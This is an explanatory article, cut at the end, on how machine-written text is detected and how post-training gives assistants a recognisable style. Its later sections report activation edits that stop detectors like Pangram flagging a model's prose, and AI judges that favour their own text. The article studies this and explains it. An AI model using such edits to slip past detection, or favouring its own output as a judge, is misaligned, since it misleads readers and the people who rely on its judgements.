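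The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish how large the distance is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the distance shrinks as models improve, and they found that larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text than smaller ones. Estimating the distance directly would require an impossible amount of text, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Because this grouping can only hide differences between texts, the true distance is at least as large as the estimate and may not shrink when the estimate does. The GPT-2 versions were also base models, so they lacked the stylistic patterns that post-training adds.

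The inequality also lets us estimate TV from a detector's results. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages and caught at least 99.3 per cent of those a model had written from a plain prompt. Sampling error aside, TV was therefore at least 0.99 for such passages. The bound is a serious concern for detecting models that write almost like humans, but chatbots given plain prompts were far from doing so.

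### Several texts from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but reply that a detector may have more than one text to judge. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can collect hundreds of the account's posts. The bound then depends on the distance between whole collections, which approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent texts grows, unless the two distributions are identical. By their calculation, the number of texts needed is proportional to $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance means about four times as many texts are needed.

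If a construction appears in 5 per cent of human texts and 25 per cent of a model's texts, finding it multiplies the odds that a text is the model's by 0.25/0.05, or 5. Its absence multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. One text is therefore weak evidence either way, and the three quarters of the model's texts that lack the construction look slightly more likely to be human.

The effects of independent texts multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Natural logarithms measure the evidence in units called nats. On average, each of the model's texts adds

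$$0.25\ln 5+0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.95}\approx 0.225\text{ nats}.$$

Twenty texts together provide about 4.5 nats of evidence. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of $e^{4.5}$, or about 90 to 1, in favour of a machine. A typical set of twenty, in which five texts contain the construction and fifteen do not, gives the same figure. No single text in the set is unusual, since people use the construction too.

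If a detector flags any set in which at least four of the twenty texts contain the construction, it will catch 77 per cent of the model's sets and wrongly flag 1.6 per cent of the human ones. Flagging single texts that contain it would catch 25 per cent of the model's texts and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the human ones. Real detectors do much better because they combine many features.

A longer text helps for much the same reason, as Hamilton's "upon" showed. Sun's classifiers could identify the model about half the time from the first token of a response, partly because ChatGPT often began with "Certainly". Their accuracy rose as they saw more of the response and began to level off at about 256 tokens. In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by about 15 per cent, but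 longer passages still helped.

They also trained a simple classifier on pairs of texts from the same source, and its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for single texts. This gain is surprisingly large, because doubling the evidence would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81 if the scores for human and machine texts followed normal distributions with the same spread. The pairing may also have helped in another way, perhaps by giving the classifier more examples to learn from.

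The weakest assumption in the twenty-text example is that the texts are independent, because people have habits. Suppose that one person in eight uses the construction in 40 per cent of their texts and nobody else uses it. The overall human rate is still 5 per cent. But eight of twenty texts by one of these people would typically contain the construction, and the calculation would give odds of about 23,000 to 1 that a machine wrote them. More texts by the same person would strengthen the wrong conclusion. A detector can avoid this mistake only by also using features that separate the model from people who share its habit. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to texts that depend on each other, and find that detection then requires a larger sample.

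Sometimes there is only one text to judge, as with a student's essay. Comparing it with the student's earlier work is risky because, as O'Sullivan points out, students' styles change as they learn and vary with the task and the help they receive. He says in University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human* (2025) that stylometry, the statistical study of style, "has no place in judging authorship in education". McGovern and colleagues, whose own classifier did well, likewise advise teachers not to trust any classifier's result for an individual text until researchers know more about how confident to be in it.

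Both warnings concern methods less accurate than the best commercial detectors, but even a very accurate detector can lead to many false accusations if cheating is rare. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 99 per cent of machine texts and wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of human ones. The detector will flag 99 machine essays and about 59 human ones, so more than a third of the accused students will be innocent.

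## How post-training gives a model a recognisable style

Most of the style that readers and detectors recognise appears during post-training, when developers train a model that has already learned to predict text to be an assistant. An assistant and its base model have the same architecture and original training data, so the differences between their writing show what post-training added.

### The same model before and after

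Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in text from two sizes of Llama 3, each as a base model and as an assistant, and from two versions of GPT-4o. All four assistants wrote dense, noun-heavy prose. They used more present participial clauses than humans do, and they used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, like "development" and "robustness") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates. The assistants wrote dense prose even when continuing transcripts of speech.

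The larger Llama and GPT-4o models generally departed from human grammar in the same ways as the smaller ones. This suggests that the style is not a sign of limited ability, because if it were, larger models should show less of it.

The base models also overused some words, but mostly by accident. The smaller one used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. The assistants' overused words look more like a shared pattern. "Palpable", "camaraderie" and "intricate" are among the most overused words of both GPT-4o and the larger Llama assistant, although different companies trained them.

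Base models still do not write exactly like people. A classifier that added up the evidence from each feature distinguished a base model's text from human text with about 75 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The same method was well over 90 per cent accurate for the assistants.

### How training turns a mild preference into a habit

Preference training rewards answers that people like, and usually charges the model a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

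$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from the original. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this change.

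At the best possible $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot increase $J$. This means that $r(y)-\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an ordinary update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

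The exponential makes small preferences matter. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1 per cent of the starting model's answers, and that including it raises the reward by 0.3, all else being equal. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, which *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes as the standard default in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The constant $Z$ cancels in the odds, so

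$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{0.3/0.1}\approx 0.0101\times 20.1\approx 0.203.$$

The odds rise about twentyfold, and the phrase now appears in about 17 per cent of answers.

A reward difference of 0.3 is small. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers the higher-scoring of two answers with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. For $d = 0.3$ this is 57 per cent. Training on a preference this weak can therefore turn an occasional phrase into one that appears in one of every six answers.

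The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same reward, the phrase would appear in about 1.3 per cent of answers at $\beta=1$ and about 80 per cent at $\beta=0.05$. At $\beta=0$ the objective no longer refers to the starting model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so nothing in it limits the drift.

In this example, the phrase appears in every sixth answer even though no rater asked for that, because raters compared single answers and the reward has no term for how often the phrase appears in other conversations. A reader might enjoy "a rich tapestry" once and be tired of it by the tenth time, but the training doesn't account for that. By contrast, a model trained to imitate human text learns to match how often people use a phrase. If people use it in 1 per cent of their answers, a model that predicts those answers well will also use it in about 1 per cent.

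The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training doesn't reach. Reward models also don't give every use of a phrase the same bonus, and some developers leave out the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose final stage, reinforcement learning, has no such penalty. The calculation is therefore more useful as evidence that a slight preference can produce a strong habit than as a prediction of how strong a particular habit will be.

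### Where the preferences come from

Developers can check which outputs their own rewards favour. OpenAI has published one such investigation, into why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, a habit people noticed in late 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Responses with that personality therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

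One training reward was meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style, but it unintentionally favoured the words "goblin" and "gremlin" too. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to outputs with either word than to other outputs on the same problem. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many examples containing them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than its predecessor.

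Researchers outside AI companies must rely on indirect evidence. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts for no obvious reason and were also overused by ChatGPT-3.5. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. All 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model probably did not just copy their rates from its original training data.

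A popular theory was that language models overuse "delve" because of the dialect of the people who rate answers for AI companies, since the word is supposedly common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from national varieties of English. However, the collection had only about a million words for most varieties, too few to measure how often a rare word is used.

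*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares a small Llama 3.2 base model with the assistant made from it by giving both the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The assistant used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human originals. Some of the increases are unreliable, because 0.6 uses per million is only one or two uses in the whole collection. The list also includes "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

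They then tested whether people like these words. From the assistant's many versions of the same abstract, they chose pairs of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, because AI companies often hire raters there. Of these, 90 per cent were from Africa and 10 per cent from Southeast Asia. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, and participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time.

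This is weak evidence of a preference. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to twenty. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from one half, which would mean no preference. Its figures imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 49 to 56 per cent, which includes one half. Participants also tended to reject versions containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Something similar happened with "delve" in the 2024 study, perhaps because people had learned to associate these words with AI.

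Even if the 52.4 per cent is right, a preference of that size would not be enough on its own to explain why "underscore" became 29 times as common. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, which at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds by 2.6. For a 29-fold increase, raters would have to prefer answers containing the word about 58 per cent of the time. That is still a mild preference, but it is stronger than the one the experiment found for whole abstracts full of such words.

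There is better evidence that raters prefer typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered its wording more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe this by splitting the reward into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for typicality, $r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

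$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally useful answers, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2, which squares each probability, as a temperature of 0.5 does. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, which would make $\gamma$ about 7 at $\beta=0.1$. That figure is only suggestive, because the estimates used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

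In the paper's examples of this sharpening, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Three stories that had to begin "Without a goodbye" all continued with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold.

A preference for typical text can explain why a model repeats itself, but it doesn't easily explain why it overuses words like "tapestry" and "underscore". Those words are rare in human writing, so a bonus for probable wording should generally make them rarer. Raters must like something else about answers that contain them, or the words must come from another part of training. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, writes in Interconnects that companies often pay people by the item to create training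 data, which discourages them from spending time on rich or difficult writing. He also argues that optimising for the average user removes the quirks that give writing a voice.

The origin of the "not X, but Y" habit is less certain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes it mainly to human feedback, but also to the advertising copy and motivational posts in the original training data, where the construction is common. The paper presents this as an inference, because it compared assistants with people and not with base models. In the tests described in the opening section, reward models favoured answers that used the construction over others of equal quality, which is more direct evidence that training can reinforce it.

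### Removing the difference inside the model

Comparing outputs can show whether post-training changes a model's style, but not how the model produces that style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They took the first 75 to 100 tokens of 500 human texts, divided equally among college essays, news, scientific abstracts, fiction and opinion pieces. For each opening, they compared the author's own continuation with one by a base model and one by its post-trained counterpart, keeping only model texts within 20 per cent of the human length.

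They first measured how much each continuation overlapped with a collection of about 600 billion tokens of mostly human text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in the collection, then averaged the lengths. In news articles the average was 11.7 words for the human text, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the post-trained ones. The order was the same in the other four genres, though the differences were small in opinion pieces (6.1, 5.1 and 4.8). The human scores are probably too high, because the collection includes some of the sources the human texts came from. That does not affect the comparison between base and post-trained models, although a base model could also raise its score by reproducing memorised text.

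The detectors found a much larger difference. Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent, respectively.

Some of this gap comes from the prompts. The base models received the opening of a document to continue, whereas the post-trained models received a chat message telling them to write, for example, a news article with a given subject and opening. Anand and colleagues therefore gave the base and post-trained versions of three models the same raw text. The detection rate was still higher for the post-trained version, by 90 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt format may explain most of the gap for Qwen, but not all of it for any of the three.

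Classifiers that Reinhart and colleagues trained on base models' text could recognise it fairly often, so it is distinguishable from human text despite the low detection rates. Commercial detectors often miss it, presumably because they learn mainly from chatbot output.

In the second part of the study, Anand and colleagues compared the activations of the base model and the post-trained model. Activations are the numbers each layer produces for every token, which later layers use to compute the next token. The researchers averaged each model's activations while it wrote continuations for 25 prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a particular pattern of change in the activations. They then removed the part of the post-trained model's activations that lay along that direction while it wrote, without changing its weights.

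Removing the direction tests whether the model uses it to produce the style or whether it merely accompanies the style. The style should weaken only in the first case. The researchers used Pangram to choose which layer's direction to remove, then tested each of 11 models on 500 new prompts.

| Post-trained model | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% | 2.0% |
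| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.4% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 26.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.2% | 89.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 95.6% | 89.8% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99.0% | 93.0% |

Removing any direction at all from a model's activations might confuse a detector. To check this, Anand and colleagues removed five random directions from each of four of the models. No random direction lowered Pangram's rate by more than 1.6 percentage points, while the real one lowered it by 70 to 99 points. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. A stricter test would use directions linked to some other property of the text, such as formality, because a random direction usually has little to do with anything the model is computing.

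Worse writing could also explain part of the fall in detection. Another language model rated the texts from 1 to 5, and removing the direction lowered scores by 0.76 points for fluency and 0.74 for relevance to the prompt. The texts remained better than the base models', especially in relevance. One of the researchers also rated 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which text, and found a loss of 0.50 points in fluency and none in relevance. Often the writing became plainer, with fewer rhetorical flourishes, but one academic essay on Chinese values became ungrammatical, with phrases like "that's change". Removing more of the direction reduced quality further.

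The direction therefore contributes to the recognisable style in most of these models, but it also contributes to their fluency and ability to follow instructions. Scores from most other detectors also changed much less than those from Pangram, which had guided the choice of layer. The experiment is more useful as evidence about where the style comes from than as a way to produce human-like text.

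Tulu-3-8B and the Llama-3.1-8B assistant come from the same base model, yet removing a single direction lowered the share of texts Pangram flagged by 73 points for Llama and only 6 for Tulu. The difference must therefore come from post-training. Tests of earlier versions of Tulu showed that removal worked well after instruction fine-tuning, with reductions of 51 to 59 points in essays, fiction and abstracts. After preference training, the reductions in those genres were 4 points or less. Pangram still flagged 99 per cent of the final model's texts, so the style remained, but removing a single direction was no longer enough to suppress it.

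### Examples as well as rewards

Instruction fine-tuning contributes to a model's style as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward assume that it adds little to the overuse of words, but much of the loss of variety happens at that stage. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a larger Tulu model's poems differed from one another at each stage of training. The diversity score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after instruction fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that instruction fine-tuning narrowed the choice of next token more than preference training did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but less in the 13-billion-parameter one.

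Instruction fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token, just as the original training did, but on example answers, some of them written by other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data, and can bring it closer to the variety of the target text whether it started out too varied or not varied enough.

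The evidence mostly supports Lambert's view in Interconnects that the chatbot style is "almost entirely applied during post-training". Next-token prediction on ordinary human text produces writing with much weaker habits, and two assistants from the same base model can produce their style in considerably different ways. The original training still matters because, in the formula for the optimum, the reward multiplies a probability that the starting model already has. The reward can therefore make "tapestry" common only if the starting model has some chance of writing it.

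This division between the two kinds of training may also become less clear. Anand and colleagues list machine-written text in the original training data as another possible source of the style. The base models in most of these comparisons learned largely from text written before chatbots were common. A newer base model trained on millions of chatbot-written web pages could pick up some of the same habits just by learning to predict that text.

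## Whether models recognise machine-written text and their own text

The strongest language models can now tell machine prose from human prose about as well as the best commercial detectors. If a text comes from a model by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, they can usually name the company too. Models have done much worse in tests of whether they can recognise text they wrote themselves.

A model can pass some tests of self-recognition without recognising its own style. To tell its own text from a person's, it only has to recognise machine-written prose, and to tell it from the text of another company's model, it only has to know how its own developer's models tend to write. Telling its text from that of a closely related model, such as its previous version, is much harder. The self-recognition experiment in the opening section compared a model's own texts with human ones, so it cannot show whether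 the model recognised its own style or just the style of AI assistants in general.

A model starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones, so it cannot recognise its own text by remembering it. It has to judge the text by its style, as an outsider would. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution".

### Early results

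*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) credits Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with the two standard tests of self-recognition. In the pairwise test, a model sees two texts and picks the one it wrote. In the individual test, it sees one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. GPT-4 scored 73.5 per cent on summaries without any training for the task. Panickssery and her colleagues also found that as fine-tuning made a model better at recognising its own summaries, the model showed more self-preference, which is the tendency to rate its own text above that of others when acting as a judge.

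Laine and colleagues (2024) included a similar test in their Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. But *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people wrote the alternative texts, so the successful models may have recognised machine prose in general rather than their own.

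Davidson and colleagues (2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. The models tended to pick the answer they judged best, whoever had written it.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied a small Llama 3 assistant that could tell which of two texts it had written. Most of this ability disappeared when they made the texts equally long. They also found a direction in the model's activations that controlled its claims of authorship. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cognitive Surgery* that pushing the activations one way along this direction made the model claim a text, and pushing them the other way made it deny having written it. This happened regardless of who wrote the text, so the direction controls the model's answer without making it more accurate.

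### A reluctance to answer yes

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. For every text, each model then answered yes or no to whether it had written the text, and chose the author from a list of the ten models.

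The models named the right author about 10–11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94 per cent of answers for the short texts and 97.7 per cent for the long ones, although these models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so its correct answers about its own texts are not evidence that it recognised them.

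The yes-or-no results need some care, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts. A model that always answered no would be right 90 per cent of the time. If it answered yes to a share $q$ of the texts, whoever had written them, its accuracy would be

$$0.1q+0.9(1-q)=0.9-0.8q.$$

The average accuracy was 82.1 per cent on short texts and 72.3 per cent on long ones. Models that could not recognise their own writing at all would get the same averages by randomly claiming about 10 per cent of the short texts and 22 per cent of the long ones as their own. The lowest score, 11.4 per cent, is what a model would get by claiming 98 per cent of the texts at random.

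GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered yes when asked whether they had written a text. A model may refuse to claim a text because it is cautious or cannot identify itself by name, as well as because it fails to recognise the style. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In another, it rejected GPT-5 as a possible author because that model "isn't released yet".

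### Picking the longer or better text

In the pairwise test, a model can't deny writing every text, but it can succeed by choosing the better text rather than recognising its own. St. Amand and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 21 models, using summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and code. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on a public leaderboard, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Models recognised their own text most often when the other author was a weaker model, and often did worse than chance when it was a stronger one.

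The researchers also asked the models which text in each pair was better. How often the models judged their own text better accounted for 61 to 89 per cent of the variation in how often they recognised it, depending on the kind of text. This supports the explanation by Davidson and colleagues and helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A strong model that picks the better text as its own will seem to recognise its writing when the other text comes from a weak model, but not when it comes from a strong one.

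Quality may not fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do in the pairwise test against a rival with the same Elo score. Of the 23 models, 21 had estimates above 50 per cent, 17 of them by more than the statistical uncertainty. This suggests some self-recognition, but Elo scores are only a rough guide to the quality of these particular texts, and a model that simply liked its own style would also score above 50 per cent.

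Barkhordar and Thapa found that models followed an even simpler rule with computer code, tending to pick the longer solution as their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its own solution 83.9 per cent of the time when the other was by DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were usually shorter, and 31.5 per cent of the time when it was by GPT-5, whose solutions were usually longer. Across 14 such pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. GPT-5 identified its own code in 81.9 per cent of its pairs with Grok 4 Fast, but always picking the longer solution would have been correct in 97.5 per cent.

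For single solutions, Barkhordar and Thapa used a measure that blind guessing cannot raise:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{own})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{other})\big].$$

A model whose answers don't depend on who wrote the text scores 50 per cent, however often it answers yes. The five models scored between 49 and 58 per cent on all three sets of programming problems, and only two of the 15 results differed reliably from 50.

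The researchers then removed comments and other annotations from the code and gave the variables neutral names. Ten of the twelve results they retested were no better than chance, and the other two reflected differences in length. A trained classifier could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the code contained evidence that the models were not using.

In a related test, models had to say which of two coding solutions a named model had written. For two of the pairs, every judge did worse than chance. They could tell the styles apart but matched them to the wrong models. The judges were mostly small or fast models from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models or for prose.

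### Self-preference without self-recognition

A model acting as a judge can favour its own text without recognising it as its own. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that self-preference is linked to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's wording is to a model. A model usually assigns high probability to its own wording, so a general preference for probable text would lead it to favour its own. The human raters discussed in the previous section also preferred probable wording, though they had not written the answers.

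If recognition drives self-preference, a model that learns to recognise its own text should favour it more. St. Amand and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three open models on labelled examples, half of them the model's own text, until each got better at recognising its own. The models then preferred their own text more often, typically by 25 percentage points when comparing two texts and 7 points when judging one at a time. The training could also make a model favour its own answers when it judged responses to a standard set of 805 instructions.

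This confirms that recognition and self-preference are connected, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other in ordinary models. Models already tend to treat "Which text is mine?" and "Which text is better?" as similar questions, so training that changes their answer to one is likely to change their answer to the other.

Measuring self-preference is difficult because a model's own text may really be better. Barkhordar and Thapa dealt with this by having both authors, X and Y, judge the same pairs:

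$$\Delta=P(X\text{ chosen}\mid X\text{ judges})-P(X\text{ chosen}\mid Y\text{ judges}).$$

If both judges think X's solution is better, their shared opinion cancels out. Only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own solutions, and this preference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and variable names. Since the models could barely recognise their own solutions when shown one at a time, a preference for certain surface features is a simpler explanation than self-recognition.

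A judge used in training could therefore reward the style of its own model family without recognising anything.

### Information that does not reach the answer

In August 2025, Zhou and colleagues tried to make models answer correctly about single texts. They used three open models of about 8 billion parameters each, with average accuracies between 39 and 49 per cent. Their method edits the activations while the model answers and leaves the weights unchanged. They describe it as awakening an awareness that the models already have.

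They first gave a model texts that it had written and texts by another author, and recorded the final layer's activations for each. For each group, they found the 64 directions that best captured its activations. If $\mathbf{h}$ stands for the activations on a new text, and $V_s$ and $V_o$ for the directions belonging to the model's own texts and the others, the method compares

$$E_s=\lVert V_s^{\top}\mathbf{h}\rVert\quad\text{and}\quad E_o=\lVert V_o^{\top}\mathbf{h}\rVert.$$

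These measure how much of $\mathbf{h}$ lies along each set of directions. If $E_s$ is larger, the method treats the text as the model's own and pushes the activations towards the answer "yes". Otherwise it pushes them towards "no". Average accuracy rose to 83 per cent for Qwen, 66 for Llama and 88 for the DeepSeek model.

The comparison of $E_s$ with $E_o$ determines the answer here, and the model only reports it. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain information about the source of a text. This is not very surprising, because the text itself contains the same information, and simple word counts can recover much of it. The result could occur even if the model did not represent any text as its own.

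The method was also sometimes much worse at telling one model from another than at telling a model from a person, even with labelled examples and access to the activations. With Qwen, it was right 99.5 per cent of the time when the other texts were by people, 94 per cent when they were by ChatGPT and 66 per cent when they were by Llama.

### Human or machine

During the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the winning story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, argue that the method would have worked just a few months later.

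Each model received a single text and had no web access, other tools or samples of anyone's writing. It had to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the prose was by AI, and separately how much of the ideas. It also had to list the features it relied on, quote an example of each, and say what decided its answer.

The researchers tested 72 models on 860 documents in which the ideas and the prose each came from a human or a machine, covering all four combinations. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was right 94 per cent of the time about whether a human or a machine wrote the prose, with each combination weighted equally. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55 per cent, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 75.

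Fable 5.2 made no mistakes on human prose and correctly identified 96.5 per cent of the texts written entirely by a machine. Most of its errors were on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, which it classified correctly 81 per cent of the time. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words, so a perfect score may be impossible.

False positives were also rare. In a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human texts and Pangram flagged none, while both caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts. Many of these texts were public, so the models could have been trained on them. Desai and colleagues therefore also used 1,000 news articles published after every model in that test had been released. Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8 per cent of the articles that Pangram classified as human, although nobody knows for certain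 that humans wrote them.

An elaborate prompt improved accuracy only slightly. On about 5,500 documents, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged the prose correctly 88.3 per cent of the time when the researchers asked only the question, and 89.8 per cent with the full prompt.

The reasons a model gives are less reliable than its verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the first chatbots. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The model was probably using the date to justify a verdict it would have reached anyway.

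### Which developer's model

To test whether models can identify a text's source more precisely, Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write a total of 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models to name each text's author without giving them a list to choose from. The table shows how often four of the five models named the right developer.

| Judge | Anthropic's texts | OpenAI's texts | Google's texts | Texts from eight other developers |
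|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.2% | 82.7% | 32.1% | 0.2% |

For the three large developers combined, the three best judges were right about 98 per cent of the time or more. This is a big change from 2025, when the models in *Know Thyself?* did no better than guessing, even with a list of ten candidates.

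The scores would be lower if they measured how often a judge was right when it named a company. Fable 5.2 was right only 51 per cent of the time when it named Anthropic and 39 per cent when it named OpenAI, because it also attributed many of the smaller developers' texts to these two. The models of 2025 also tended to attribute everything to GPT and Claude. The best judges can now tell the large developers apart, but they still name a famous one when a style is unfamiliar.

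The judges also described each developer's style in their explanations, and the best three largely agreed. They said that GPT hedged its claims, pointed out gaps in the evidence and relied on aphorisms, while Claude treated opposing views generously, used dry humour and ended its texts quietly. They said that Gemini piled up adjectives and clichés, and invented named sources and quotations in its news articles. They also mentioned punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

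So models can describe some of their own family's habits. A single text contains little evidence of how common a habit is, so they presumably learned the rates in training. The researchers assembled these profiles from explanations of many texts, and no single answer contained one. Some of the clues are superficial. Fable 5.2 decided that a story was by Gemini partly because of its mixed apostrophes, and noted that the stylistic habits alone could fit several models. Tidying the punctuation would remove that clue without changing the wording.

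### Family resemblance

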